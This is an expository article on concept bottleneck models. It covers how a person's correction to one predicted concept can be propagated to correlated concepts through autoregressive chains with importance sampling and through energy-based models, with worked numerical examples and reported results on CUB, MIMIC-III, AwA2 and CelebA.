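# Propagating a human's concept correction to correlated concepts

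## Concept bottleneck models and what a correction changes

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that predicts a label in two stages. It first predicts human-readable attributes of the input, called concepts, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. A CBM for bird photographs might predict "yellow belly" and "hooked beak" before the species, and one for knee x-rays might predict "bone spur" before the severity of the arthritis. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design and gave it its modern form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, reviving an older idea from face and animal recognition.

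The main attraction of concept bottleneck models is that a person can correct their concept predictions. Someone who sees that the model has got a concept wrong can replace the predicted value with the true one for that input, and the model then predicts the label again without retraining. This correction, also called a test-time intervention, changes only that concept and the label in the standard design. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a yellow warbler. When a user tells the model that the bird's primary colour is yellow, the predicted probability of a yellow crown does not change, although yellow warblers are yellow all over. Several research groups have built models in which one correction also updates the related concepts.

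### From input to concepts to label

The input is $x$, the label is $y$, and the $K$ concepts are $c_1, \dots, c_K$, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. A concept predictor $g$ maps the input to predicted concepts, and a label predictor $f$ maps those to a predicted label, so that $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The predicted label depends on the input only through $g(x)$, which is why the model is called a bottleneck. For each concept $c_j$, $g$ produces a real number $\ell_j$, called a logit, which the sigmoid function $\sigma(\ell_j) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell_j})$ turns into a probability. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and large positive logits give probabilities near 1.

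Training requires examples with both concept annotations and labels, which limits the choice of data. Three image datasets recur in this literature. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Caltech distributes it with 312 yes/no attributes per image, but most CBM work uses only 112 of them and assigns the same values to every image of a species. AwA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) has photographs of 50 kinds of animal, described by 85 attributes such as stripes and hooves. CelebA has photographs of celebrities' faces, with attributes such as hair colour and glasses. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) used it in *Concept Embedding Models* to build a task with only 6 concepts and 256 classes.

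Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages:

- In independent training, $f$ learns to predict labels from the true concept values, and $g$ learns separately to predict concepts from inputs.
- In sequential training, $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the values that $g$ predicts, errors included.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising the label loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss. A small $\lambda$ puts the label first.

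On CUB the label error was 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential and 19.9% with joint, against 17.5% for an ordinary network that ignored the concepts. Joint training was therefore the best of the three without corrections, but corrections can change the order. On the x-ray task, which has ten concepts, the independent model did slightly worse than the other two without corrections and better than both when all ten concepts were set to their true values. This is because its label predictor had learned from true concept values, which are what a correction supplies.

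### Hard concepts, soft concepts and leakage

The form in which $g$ passes concepts to $f$ also affects corrections. A soft CBM passes probabilities or logits, while a hard CBM passes only zeros and ones. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) obtain these binary values by drawing many complete sets of concept values from the predicted distribution, then average the label predictions over the draws. Rounding each probability at 0.5 instead takes less computation.

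Soft concepts usually give better label accuracy, for a slightly embarrassing reason. A probability of 0.83 has room for more than the answer to "is there fur?". In the example that Havasi and colleagues use, a jointly trained network that recognises a cat puts "fur" a little above "tail", and for a dog it does the reverse. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so the concepts themselves cannot separate them, but the label predictor can read the species off the tiny difference. This is leakage: information in a concept's representation beyond the concept's own value, which the label predictor exploits. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, gave an early demonstration of it and found that the natural remedies did not fully work. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) puts a number on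 it, the mutual information between the label and the soft concepts $\hat{c}$ once the hard concepts $c$ are known:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the soft values tell the label predictor nothing that the hard values do not, the difference is zero.

In Havasi and colleagues' CUB results, one soft joint model, with $\lambda = 0.01$, named the right species for 82.1% of test images but got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1% of them. Their plain hard model reached 79.5% on species and 68.0% on the full concept set. This matters for corrections because replacing a soft value with the true one erases any other information the network had encoded in it. Koh and colleagues had already seen this on the x-ray task, where a joint model with the same $\lambda$ performed slightly worse when given true concept values.

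A common recommendation for reducing leakage, which *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) traces to Margeloiu and colleagues, is to use hard concepts and train the stages independently. This lowers accuracy somewhat because the two stages can no longer adapt to each other. According to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), information can still leak through irrelevant concepts even when the concepts are hard. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete. If nobody annotated "scales", a model with no leakage has little chance of recognising reptiles. On this view, some leakage is benign, provided that training also makes the model predict well when a person supplies all the concepts. That seems right for incomplete concept sets, but it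 helps little where people need to know that the listed concepts alone produced the label.

The concept embedding model (CEM) of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues is the best-known design that gives concepts more room on purpose. It represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. For concept $j$ the network computes two vectors from the input, $\hat{c}_j^+$ for "present" and $\hat{c}_j^-$ for "absent", estimates a probability $\hat{p}_j$ from the pair, and passes on the mixture

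$$\hat{c}_j = \hat{p}_j\,\hat{c}_j^+ + (1-\hat{p}_j)\,\hat{c}_j^-.$$

Suppose a CEM gives concept $j$ a probability of 0.1, but an expert knows that the concept is present. The expert sets $\hat{p}_j$ to 1, and the label predictor receives $\hat{c}_j^+$ instead of a blend that was nine-tenths $\hat{c}_j^-$. A CEM has a richer bottleneck than a CBM, but as in a CBM, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. Training a CEM includes random simulated corrections, so the network learns to respond to them.

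### One correction in a standard model

Suppose a soft CBM predicts "yellow breast" and "yellow belly" with probability 0.40 each for a photograph. A toy label predictor with invented weights gives "yellow warbler" the probability $\sigma(2\,c_{\text{breast}} + 2\,c_{\text{belly}} - 2)$, which is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or about 0.40, before any correction. A birdwatcher then confirms that the breast is yellow. The model sets the breast to 1, keeps the belly at 0.40, and recomputes the probability of "yellow warbler" as $\sigma(0.8)$, or about 0.69.

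In models that pass on logits, a correction cannot set a concept's probability to exactly 1, because no finite logit corresponds to that probability. Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit to the 95th percentile of that concept's logits over the training data if the concept is present, or to the 5th percentile if it is absent. They also corrected related CUB concepts in groups, so a person who reports the wing colour settles "red wing", "black wing" and every other wing colour in one answer. This hand-written rule carries a correction across concepts only within a group, so correcting the breast colour does not change the belly colour, which is in a different group.

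Why does the belly stay at 0.40? Koh and colleagues do write of "propagating" a correction, but they mean from the concepts forward to the label. The concept predictor computes each $p(c_j \mid x)$ from the input, and the input has not changed. Behind this lies an assumption that Vandenhirtz and colleagues write out: given the input, the concepts are independent of one another, so that

$$p(c_1, \dots, c_K \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{K} p(c_j \mid x).$$

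If that were true, ignoring the correction would be right, because knowing the breast colour would give no information about the belly beyond what the photograph already shows.

### Propagation

Propagation is the update that the independence assumption rules out. Let $S$ be the set of concepts that a person has corrected and $c_S$ their values. A model that propagates replaces

$$p(c_j \mid x) \quad\text{by}\quad p(c_j \mid x, c_S)$$

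for every concept $j$ outside $S$. To do so exactly it needs a joint distribution over the concepts for each image, and not merely a list of separate probabilities. The table shows one such distribution for the bird above, next to the one that a standard CBM implies.

| Yellow breast | Yellow belly | Joint distribution for this image | Implied by a standard CBM | Joint distribution after "the breast is yellow" |
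|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.875 |
| yes | no | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.125 |
| no | yes | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0 |
| no | no | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0 |

Both distributions give each concept a probability of 0.40, since 0.35 + 0.05 and 0.16 + 0.24 come to the same thing. They differ in how the concepts go together. Once the birdwatcher confirms the breast, only the rows with a yellow breast remain possible, and the belly's probability becomes

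$$p(\text{belly} \mid x, \text{breast}) = \frac{0.35}{0.35 + 0.05} = 0.875.$$

The same calculation in the standard CBM's column gives 0.16/0.40, which leaves the value unchanged at 0.40. In the toy label predictor, the propagated value raises the probability of "yellow warbler" to $\sigma(1.75)$, about 0.85, compared with 0.69 after the standard correction. Propagation can also lower probabilities. If the birdwatcher had ruled out a yellow breast, the probability of a yellow belly would have fallen to 0.05/0.60, about 0.08.

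The independence assumption also causes errors before anyone corrects a concept, at least in hard CBMs. If a model draws complete sets of concepts from the standard CBM's column, exactly one of the two parts will be yellow in 48% of draws, when the correct figure for this image is 10%. Havasi and colleagues give the example of "fur" and "scales", which exclude each other. A model that predicts the two separately always leaves some probability that an animal has both.

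A person who confirms a yellow breast reports a fact about the bird without causing any change in it. The probability of a yellow belly rises because yellow breasts are evidence of yellow bellies. Koh and colleagues state explicitly that their interventions act on values inside the model, not on the world.

### Correlation across a dataset and dependence given the input

It is tempting to conclude that any two concepts that tend to occur together will benefit from propagation. They need not. What matters is whether the association survives once the model has seen the input, and a standard identity separates the two things. Across a dataset, the covariance of two concepts (a measure of how far they vary together) is

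$$\mathrm{Cov}(c_i, c_j) = \mathrm{Cov}\big(p(c_i{=}1 \mid x),\, p(c_j{=}1 \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(c_i, c_j \mid x)\big].$$

The covariance of the two probabilities is something that a standard CBM captures perfectly well: it predicts a yellow breast and a yellow belly for canaries, and neither for crows. What it sets to zero is $\mathrm{Cov}(c_i, c_j \mid x)$, the dependence that remains for a given image, and this alone drives propagation. When a person confirms concept $i$, the probability of concept $j$ rises by

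$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c_i, c_j \mid x)}{p(c_i{=}1 \mid x)}.$$

For the bird in the table, the covariance is 0.35 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.19. Dividing this by 0.40 gives 0.475, which is the rise from 0.40 to 0.875.

Suppose a dataset contains only sharp, well-lit photographs, and half the birds have a yellow breast and a yellow belly while the other half have neither. The two concepts are perfectly correlated across the dataset, but each photograph shows both colors clearly. Given a photograph of a yellow bird, the joint distribution puts probability 1 on "yes, yes", so confirming the breast color doesn't change the probability that the belly is yellow. Concepts are dependent given the input only when they share some uncertainty. For example, evening light can make yellow hard to tell from buff, and a person who then identifies the breast color has largely identified the belly color too.

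A better concept predictor should therefore leave less for propagation to do, but real predictors are often confident and wrong. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.015 to the breast and belly both being yellow, 0.005 to each case where only one is, and 0.975 to neither. Its prediction for the belly looks nearly certain, with a 0.02 probability of yellow. If a person reports a yellow breast, that probability jumps to 0.015/0.02, or 0.75. The update depends entirely on small probabilities that hardly affected the original prediction, and a model has the least data to learn these from.

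### Measuring what corrections achieve

Researchers summarise the effect of corrections with an intervention curve, which plots concept accuracy or label accuracy against the number of corrected concepts. The area under the curve reduces it to one number. In a standard CBM, the concept accuracy curve rises only when the person corrects a concept the model got wrong, and then only by that one concept. The curve can rise faster in a model that propagates corrections. Experimenters nearly always simulate the person by copying the true values from the dataset's annotations. This assumes an expert who makes no mistakes, as Koh and colleagues concede about their bird results.

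The shape of the curve also depends on the selection policy, the rule that chooses which concept to correct next. A random policy picks any concept with equal chance. An uncertainty-based policy picks the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared these and several other policies on standard CBMs. On CUB, halving the label error took 43 corrections in random order and 12 in order of uncertainty. When they corrected whole groups of related concepts at once, the gap narrowed to 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 in order of uncertainty. A good policy can therefore save many corrections without propagation, so any saving from a propagating model has to be measured against a standard CBM with the same policy.

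Propagation also affects which concept the person should correct next. In a standard CBM, correcting one concept doesn't change the other probabilities, so the uncertainty ranking of the remaining concepts stays the same. In a propagating model, each correction reorders them. Before the birdwatcher's correction, the belly has a probability of 0.40, which makes it one of the most uncertain concepts, and the birdwatcher would soon have to check it. The correction raises that probability to 0.875, so the belly drops down the ranking and the birdwatcher can check the beak next.

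## Predicting concepts in sequence: autoregressive models

Havasi and colleagues obtain the joint distribution that propagation needs by predicting the concepts one at a time. Each prediction uses the input and all the concepts before it:

$$p(c_1, \dots, c_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}).$$

A model of this form is autoregressive, which means each value in a sequence depends on the earlier ones. The equation holds for every probability distribution, so it allows any form of dependence between concepts. Havasi and colleagues adapted the idea from classifier chains, an older method for predicting several labels at once.

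In their bird model, an image network extracts features from the photograph, and each of the 112 concepts has its own small two-layer network. The network for the 50th concept receives the image features and the values of the first 49 concepts. During training, those 49 values come from the annotations. For a new photograph, the model has to sample the concept values in order, first $c_1$, then $c_2$ given $c_1$, and so on. It does this 200 times and averages the resulting label predictions.

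This structure matters more for hard concepts than for soft ones. In a soft CBM, the label predictor receives the probabilities and can learn during training that two concepts exclude each other. A hard CBM that draws its concepts independently will sometimes pass on an impossible combination, such as fur with scales, that its label predictor never received in training. For the yellow bird of the previous section, a chain draws the breast as yellow with probability 0.40, and then the belly with probability 0.875 or 0.08, depending on the breast. Exactly one of the two parts is then yellow in 10% of draws, which is the correct rate, whereas independent draws give 48%. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), plain hard CBMs also started far below the models proposed there and improved much more slowly over the first few corrections, especially on AwA2.

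Hard values also make corrections easy to insert. A person's answer is a 0 or a 1, like the values in the chain, so it can replace a sampled value without the percentile rule that logits require.

### Correcting early and late concepts

Suppose a chain has only two concepts, "grey wings" ($c_1$) followed by "grey back" ($c_2$). For one photograph, the model gives grey wings a probability of 0.3. It gives a grey back a probability of 0.9 if the wings are grey and 0.2 if they are not. Before any correction, the probability of a grey back is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

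The model's probability for the back becomes 0.9 if a person confirms the grey wings and 0.2 if the person rules them out. Correcting an early concept directly updates the later ones because their networks take the early concept as an input.

Correcting the back is harder. No network in the chain predicts the wings from the back, and a model that simply set $c_2$ to 1 would still draw grey wings 30% of the time. The right answer comes from reasoning backwards with Bayes' rule:

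$$p(c_1{=}1 \mid x, c_2{=}1) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.27}{0.41} \approx 0.66.$$

Ruling out a grey back would lower the probability of grey wings to 0.03/0.59, or about 0.05. This calculation is easy with two concepts, but with 112 concepts and one late correction, the sum in the denominator could include as many as $2^{111}$ combinations, so the model has to estimate the answer.

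### Importance sampling

Havasi and colleagues use importance sampling, a method that draws from a convenient distribution and then reweights the draws to represent the distribution of interest. It works as follows:

1. Go through the concepts in order. At a corrected concept, insert the person's value. At any other concept, draw a value from the model's probability, given the image and the values so far.
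2. Give the finished set a weight. This is the product of the probabilities that the model assigned to the person's values, each computed from the earlier values in that set.
3. Repeat until there are $M$ sets.
4. Average the label predictions over the sets, in proportion to their weights.

If $S$ is the set of corrected concepts and $\hat{c}_k$ is the person's value for concept $k$, the weight of set $m$ and the final prediction are

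$$w_m = \prod_{k \in S} p\big(\hat{c}_k \mid x, c^{(m)}_1, \dots, c^{(m)}_{k-1}\big), \qquad p(y \mid x, \hat{c}_S) \approx \frac{\sum_m w_m\, p(y \mid c^{(m)})}{\sum_m w_m}.$$

Suppose a person confirms the grey back and the model draws 200 sets. About 60 of them will have grey wings. Each of these gets a weight of 0.9, the probability the model assigns to a grey back when the wings are grey. The other 140 each get a weight of 0.2. The sets with grey wings then carry 54 of the total weight of 54 + 28 = 82, or 0.66, as Bayes' rule requires. If the person had corrected only the wings, every set would have had the same weight, and the procedure would have been ordinary sampling.

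### Improbable corrections and the order of the chain

This method works worst when the model has been confidently wrong, which is when people most need to correct it. In the earlier example, the model is nearly certain that neither the breast nor the belly is yellow. If the breast comes first in the chain and a person reports a yellow belly, the probability of a yellow breast should rise from 0.02 to 0.75.

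Out of 200 draws, only about 4 will have a yellow breast, and these carry three-quarters of the weight. By the standard formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w_m)^2 / \sum w_m^2$, the 200 weighted draws are equivalent to about 7 unweighted ones. The estimate is 0.60 if 2 draws have a yellow breast and 0.82 if 6 do. With only 10 draws, there is an 82% chance that none has a yellow breast. The estimate is then zero, and the correction has no effect on the breast, although the model's distribution implies a large one. The problem is worse when several improbable corrections are made at once, because the weights multiply.

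The order of the chain determines which corrections have this problem, because a correction near the start needs less reweighting than one near the end. It would make sense to start the chain with the concepts people are most likely to correct, but an uncertainty-based policy picks different concepts for different photographs, so no fixed order suits them all. Any order can in principle represent the same joint distribution, but each network learns from limited data, so different orders will also give somewhat different distributions.

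The order in which a person corrects concepts is a separate choice, and it affects accuracy even without an autoregressive predictor. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which does not use one, ranks concepts by relevance and redundancy. Correcting three concepts in that order brought accuracy on CelebA close to perfect, while correcting concepts in random order gave consistently lower accuracy.

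### The original experiments

Havasi and colleagues tested the chain on CUB and on hospital records from MIMIC-III, a public database of patients in critical care. The hospital task was to predict an early warning score, which ranges from 0 to 15 and alerts staff to abnormal vital signs. The records covered 17,289 patients and 796,250 time steps, and no patient appeared in both the training and test data. MIMIC-III has no concept annotations, so the researchers defined 22 concepts, such as "mild fever" (which adds 1 to the score) and "severe hypotension" (which adds 3).

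The table gives Havasi and colleagues' results before any correction, in percent. "All concepts" is the share of test examples for which the model predicted every concept correctly.

| Model | MIMIC-III, all concepts | MIMIC-III, label | CUB, all concepts | CUB, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Hard | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard autoregressive | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

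With the chain, hard concepts matched soft ones on MIMIC-III labels and came within a point of them on CUB. The largest gain was 13.4 points, on the full set of CUB concepts. The CUB results probably overstate how much the method helps in general. Images of a species share their concept values, so knowing a few concepts can be almost enough to identify the species, which determines the rest. A dataset with separate annotations for each photograph would have weaker dependencies for a chain to learn.

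To simulate corrections, the researchers supplied the true concept values one group at a time, such as all the concepts derived from blood pressure. The autoregressive model had the best label accuracy under correction on both datasets, while the soft sequential and joint models got worse. This is good evidence that the chain is compatible with corrections, but weaker evidence about how much propagation helps, because the autoregressive model also started with better concept predictions than the plain hard model.

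### The side channel

A chain cannot help when the concept set omits something the label depends on. For this case, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unannotated binary variables that the model learns to use because they improve label prediction. They used 20 such variables for MIMIC-III and 100 for CUB. A user who wants an explanation based only on the named concepts can turn the side channel off. A small network then estimates the extra variables from the concepts, so they add no further information from the image.

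The side channel also gives a way to measure how complete a concept set is. The completeness score is

$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)},$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A score of 1 means that the image holds no information about the label beyond what the concepts already provide. On CUB, the score reached 1 before the accuracy of predicting species from the true concepts had peaked. Havasi and colleagues explain that some concepts carry information that is missing from the image, such as the colour of a belly that the photograph does not show. In such cases a person's correction supplies something that no predictor could have worked out from the image.

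When Havasi and colleagues trained on only some of the concepts, adding a side channel closed the gap to soft joint models. Corrections on MIMIC-III worked as well as in a model trained on every concept. On CUB, they were less effective with only one or two concept groups but soon caught up. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* objects that side channels sacrifice both interpretability and the ability to intervene. The concern about interpretability is fair, since the extra variables may have no human meaning, but the claim about intervention fits poorly with these results. However, the results come from test data that resemble the training data, and *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) found that models which let information bypass the concepts, such as CEMs, respond worse to corrections on unfamiliar inputs.

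Designs with a side channel of extra variables also typically leave those variables unchanged when a person corrects a named concept, even if the variables are related to that concept, as Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*.

### Slow inference and independent training

Vandenhirtz and colleagues later timed the autoregressive model against a plain hard CBM on CUB. Both took equally long to pass over the training set, but the autoregressive model took 15 times as long as the hard CBM on the test set. It is slower at test time because it has to predict 112 concepts one after another, whereas in training the annotations supply all the earlier concepts at once. Havasi and colleagues, however, had found training slower as well, at 83 seconds per epoch against 51 on CUB, and 173 against 27 on MIMIC-III, where the main network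 is so small that the chain takes up most of the time.

Someone who checks one photograph at a time may not mind a 15-fold slowdown, but it is a more serious problem for training the label predictor. Joint training would require drawing concept sets in sequence at every training step, so both groups train the label predictor independently of the concept predictor. Vandenhirtz and colleagues credit this for the autoregressive model's strength towards the end of the intervention curve, the only place where it matches or beats their own stochastic model. But the label predictor never learns to cope with the concept predictor's mistakes.

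Results before correction were mixed. On CUB, the autoregressive model reached 69.2% label accuracy, against 67.7% for the hard CBM. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 68.9% against 69.7%. Its average accuracy per concept on CUB was 95.3%, barely above the hard CBM's 95.0%. This 0.3-point gain is not directly comparable with the 13.4-point gain in the original experiments, because the measures differ. A chain mainly makes the concepts agree with one another, which has little effect on an average over single concepts. Under correction, the autoregressive model did better than the hard CBM.

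The clearest failure was on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Vandenhirtz and colleagues used 892 concepts for this dataset. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, labeled the concepts instead of human annotators. The autoregressive model's intervention curve dipped, so some corrections made its predictions worse. Vandenhirtz and colleagues think this probably happened because the label predictor, which was trained independently, was poorly matched to the concept predictors, given such noisy labels.

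That is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and sampling error could have contributed. They cut the number of draws from 100 to 10 in this experiment to save memory. If the cut also applied to the autoregressive baseline, 10 weighted draws would have had to represent a distribution over 892 concepts.

Partial corrections can also reduce performance in a model that does no sampling. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system for assessing brain tumours that uses fixed rules to compute some concepts from others, such as a percentage change from two measurements. When the researchers corrected concepts in random order, performance fell below the uncorrected baseline after more than two corrections. They attribute this to inconsistencies between corrected and uncorrected values along the chain of rules.

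### Faster alternatives to a fixed sequence

Recent work offers several ways to reduce the computation, though most of this work comes from outside the literature on human corrections. The model in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) starts with every concept hidden and reveals them over a series of steps. It predicts the concepts within a step independently, but conditions each step on the concepts already revealed. Revealing eight concepts at a time would reduce 112 steps to 14, but would ignore dependencies among the eight. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), the model improved calibration and concept accuracy on unfamiliar inputs in experiments. It is still unclear how well the model would respond to a person's corrections.

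Models of this kind are closely related to any-order autoregressive models, which, as *Self-Speculative Masked Diffusions* (2025) explains, learn to predict the remaining variables from any given subset. For a concept bottleneck, this would remove the difference between early and late corrections, because the corrected concepts would be the given subset. The model would also need no importance weights. The network's task would be harder, however, because it would have to learn to predict from many subsets instead of a single sequence.

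Autoregressive models can sample faster while still predicting in sequence. In *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models*, Hassan et al. (2026) report joint sampling up to 20 times faster on tasks such as brain-signal recordings and tabular regression, but they did not test concept models.

A model can also let each concept depend on only a few others. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does this with a causal graph. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) compiles such a graph into a circuit of sums and products that computes conditional probabilities exactly, without sampling. Computation time is proportional to the size of the circuit, which grows exponentially in the worst case.

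## Scoring concepts and class together: energy-based models

A chain predicts concepts in a fixed order, so it handles early and late corrections differently. An energy-based model has no such order and gives a single score to a complete set of values, one for each concept and one for the label. This score, called the energy, is low when the values fit together. For a photograph of a yellow warbler, the combination of yellow breast, yellow belly and "yellow warbler" should have a low energy, and the same combination with a black belly should have a higher one. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a concept model based on this idea, the energy-based concept bottleneck model (ECBM).

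### Three energies and their sum

In their experiments the label is always a class, such as a bird species. The ECBM computes three energies:

- The class energy $E_{\text{class}}(x, y)$ is low when the class fits the image.
- The concept energy $E_{\text{concept}}(x, c)$ is low when the concept values fit the image. It is a sum of $K$ terms, and each term involves a single concept.
- The global energy $E_{\text{global}}(c, y)$ is low when the concept values and the class fit each other. The image plays no part in it.

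The joint energy is their weighted sum,

$$E_{\text{joint}}(x, c, y) = E_{\text{class}}(x, y) + \lambda_c\, E_{\text{concept}}(x, c) + \lambda_g\, E_{\text{global}}(c, y),$$

and the Boltzmann distribution, borrowed from physics, turns it into probabilities:

$$p(c, y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E_{\text{joint}}(x, c, y)}}{\sum_{c', y'} e^{-E_{\text{joint}}(x, c', y')}}.$$

Only differences in energy affect the probabilities. A combination with an energy 1 lower than another's is $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable.

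The networks that compute these energies take as input a "present" and an "absent" vector for each concept, as in a CEM, and one vector for each class. An ECBM learns its concept vectors once and uses the same ones for every image, whereas a CEM computes new ones from each image.

### How a correction reaches the other concepts

To condition on a correction, the model fixes the corrected concepts $c_S$ at the person's values and compares only the combinations that agree with them. Xu and colleagues state this as their Proposition 3.1. If $c_R$ stands for the remaining concepts, then

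$$p(c_R, y \mid x, c_S) = \frac{e^{-E_{\text{joint}}(x, c, y)}}{\sum_{c_R', y'} e^{-E_{\text{joint}}(x, (c_S, c_R'), y')}}.$$

Adding up over the classes gives the distribution of the remaining concepts alone, which is the propagated prediction.

Suppose there are only two concepts, and ignore the class for the moment. The table gives invented energies for one image.

| First concept | Second concept | Energy | $e^{-\text{energy}}$ | Probability | Probability after "the first is present" |
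|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0 |
| present | absent | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| absent | present | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0 |
| present | present | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

The second concept starts with a probability of about 0.46. Once a person confirms the first, only two rows remain, and the probability of the second rises to 0.82/(0.37 + 0.82), or 0.69. Ruling out the first concept would lower it to 0.27. The energies are symmetric, so correcting the second concept would have exactly the same effect on the first, and the model needs no importance weights to update the first from the second.

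The correction propagates here because the two concepts together have an energy of 0.2, much less than the sum of their separate energies, 1 + 1 = 2. If their joint energy were 2, the second concept would have a probability of 0.27 whatever the person said about the first.

In an ECBM, only the global energy can produce such a discount. Summing the class out of the joint distribution shows why:

$$p(c \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\lambda_c E_{\text{concept}}(x, c_k)} \;\times\; \sum_{y} e^{-E_{\text{class}}(x, y)\, -\, \lambda_g E_{\text{global}}(c, y)}.$$

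The product treats every concept separately. If $\lambda_g$ is zero, the sum over classes is the same for every set of concepts, so the model makes the same independence assumption as a standard CBM. If $\lambda_g$ is positive, concepts can affect each other directly inside the global network and also through the class. For example, confirming a yellow breast makes "yellow warbler" fit better, which in turn favors a yellow belly.

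### Training the energies

Each energy has its own training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the true values. For the class energy this is

$$L_{\text{class}} = E_{\text{class}}(x, y) + \log \sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-E_{\text{class}}(x, y_m)},$$

where $M$ is the number of classes. Minimising it lowers the energy of the true class and raises the energies of the others. Each term of the concept energy has a similar loss with only two alternatives, present and absent. Xu and colleagues add the three losses, giving the concept and global losses a weight of 0.3 each.

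The global loss is harder to compute because it sums over every combination of concepts and class, which for CUB is $2^{112} \times 200$, or about $10^{36}$. Xu and colleagues therefore use negative sampling, which compares the true combination with a sample of false ones. Training then directly raises the energy of only the sampled false combinations. They also corrupt some of the concept values that enter the global network during training, to make it less sensitive to the concept predictor's errors.

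The global energy never receives the image, so it learns which concepts and classes go together across the whole dataset. Propagation should depend on the association that remains given the image, which no part of the training fits directly. Adding the global energy to the other two therefore counts some evidence twice. For example, if the photograph already shows a yellow bird, the global energy further favors yellow parts occurring together. A small weight on the global energy limits this double counting, which may be why Xu and colleagues use weights of 1, 1 and 0.01 for the class, concept and global energies when the model makes predictions.

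A weight of 0.01 also limits propagation. For the bird in the first section, confirming the breast raised the probability of a yellow belly from 0.40 to 0.875, multiplying the odds by 10.5. To have the same effect through the global energy at this weight, with the class fixed, the correction would have to change the difference in global energy between "yellow belly" and "no yellow belly" by about 235.

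### Searching for the lowest energy

The formula in Proposition 3.1 is exact but unusable for 112 concepts, because after one correction the denominator still has $2^{111} \times 200$ terms. The ECBM instead looks for a single combination with low energy. It lets concepts and classes take values between 0 and 1 during the search, so that it can follow the slope of the energy downwards:

1. Start with a provisional score for every concept and class. The sigmoid function turns each concept score into a number between 0 and 1, and a similar function turns the class scores into numbers that add up to 1.
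2. Mix each concept's "present" and "absent" vectors in proportion to its number, and weight the class vectors in the same way.
3. Compute the joint energy and how it would change with each score.
4. Move all the scores a small step in the direction that lowers the energy.
5. Repeat until the energy stops falling, then round each concept to 0 or 1 and choose the class with the largest number.

After a correction, the person's values stay fixed and the search covers only the rest.

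Unlike the formula, this search doesn't give probabilities. In the two-concept example, the lowest energy before any correction is 0, for "absent, absent", so the model outputs "absent" for the second concept even though its probability of being present is 0.46. Once the person confirms the first concept, the remaining energies are 1 if the second concept is absent and 0.2 if it is present, so the output switches to "present". If the latter energy were 1.1 instead of 0.2, the correction would still raise the second concept's probability, but the output would stay "absent". An uncertainty-based selection policy can't rank the remaining concepts from this search alone, because it needs their probabilities.

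The search can also stop in the wrong place. With linear interpolation between the energies in the table, a search that starts with both concepts at 0.5 ends at the correct answer, "absent, absent". A search that starts with both at 0.6 ends at "present, present", where the energy is 0.2 and every small step raises it.

The large image network runs only once per photograph, because its features stay the same throughout the search. The three small networks run at every step, and each correction requires a new search. Xu and colleagues' released code runs the search as a separate program after training. Every step updates all the concepts at once, so the number of steps need not grow with the number of concepts, as it does in a chain. Xu and colleagues reported no running times, so it is hard to compare the ECBM's speed with the chain's 15-fold slowdown.

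### Accuracy before any correction

The table shows their results without corrections, in percent, with "all concepts" measured as it was for the chain.

| Model | CUB, all concepts | CUB, class | CelebA, all concepts | CelebA, class | AwA2, all concepts | AwA2, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 36.4 | 75.9 | 38.1 | 24.6 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
| CEM | 39.6 | 79.6 | 45.7 | 33.0 | 79.6 | 90.8 |
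| ECBM | 71.3 | 81.2 | 47.8 | 34.3 | 85.4 | 91.2 |

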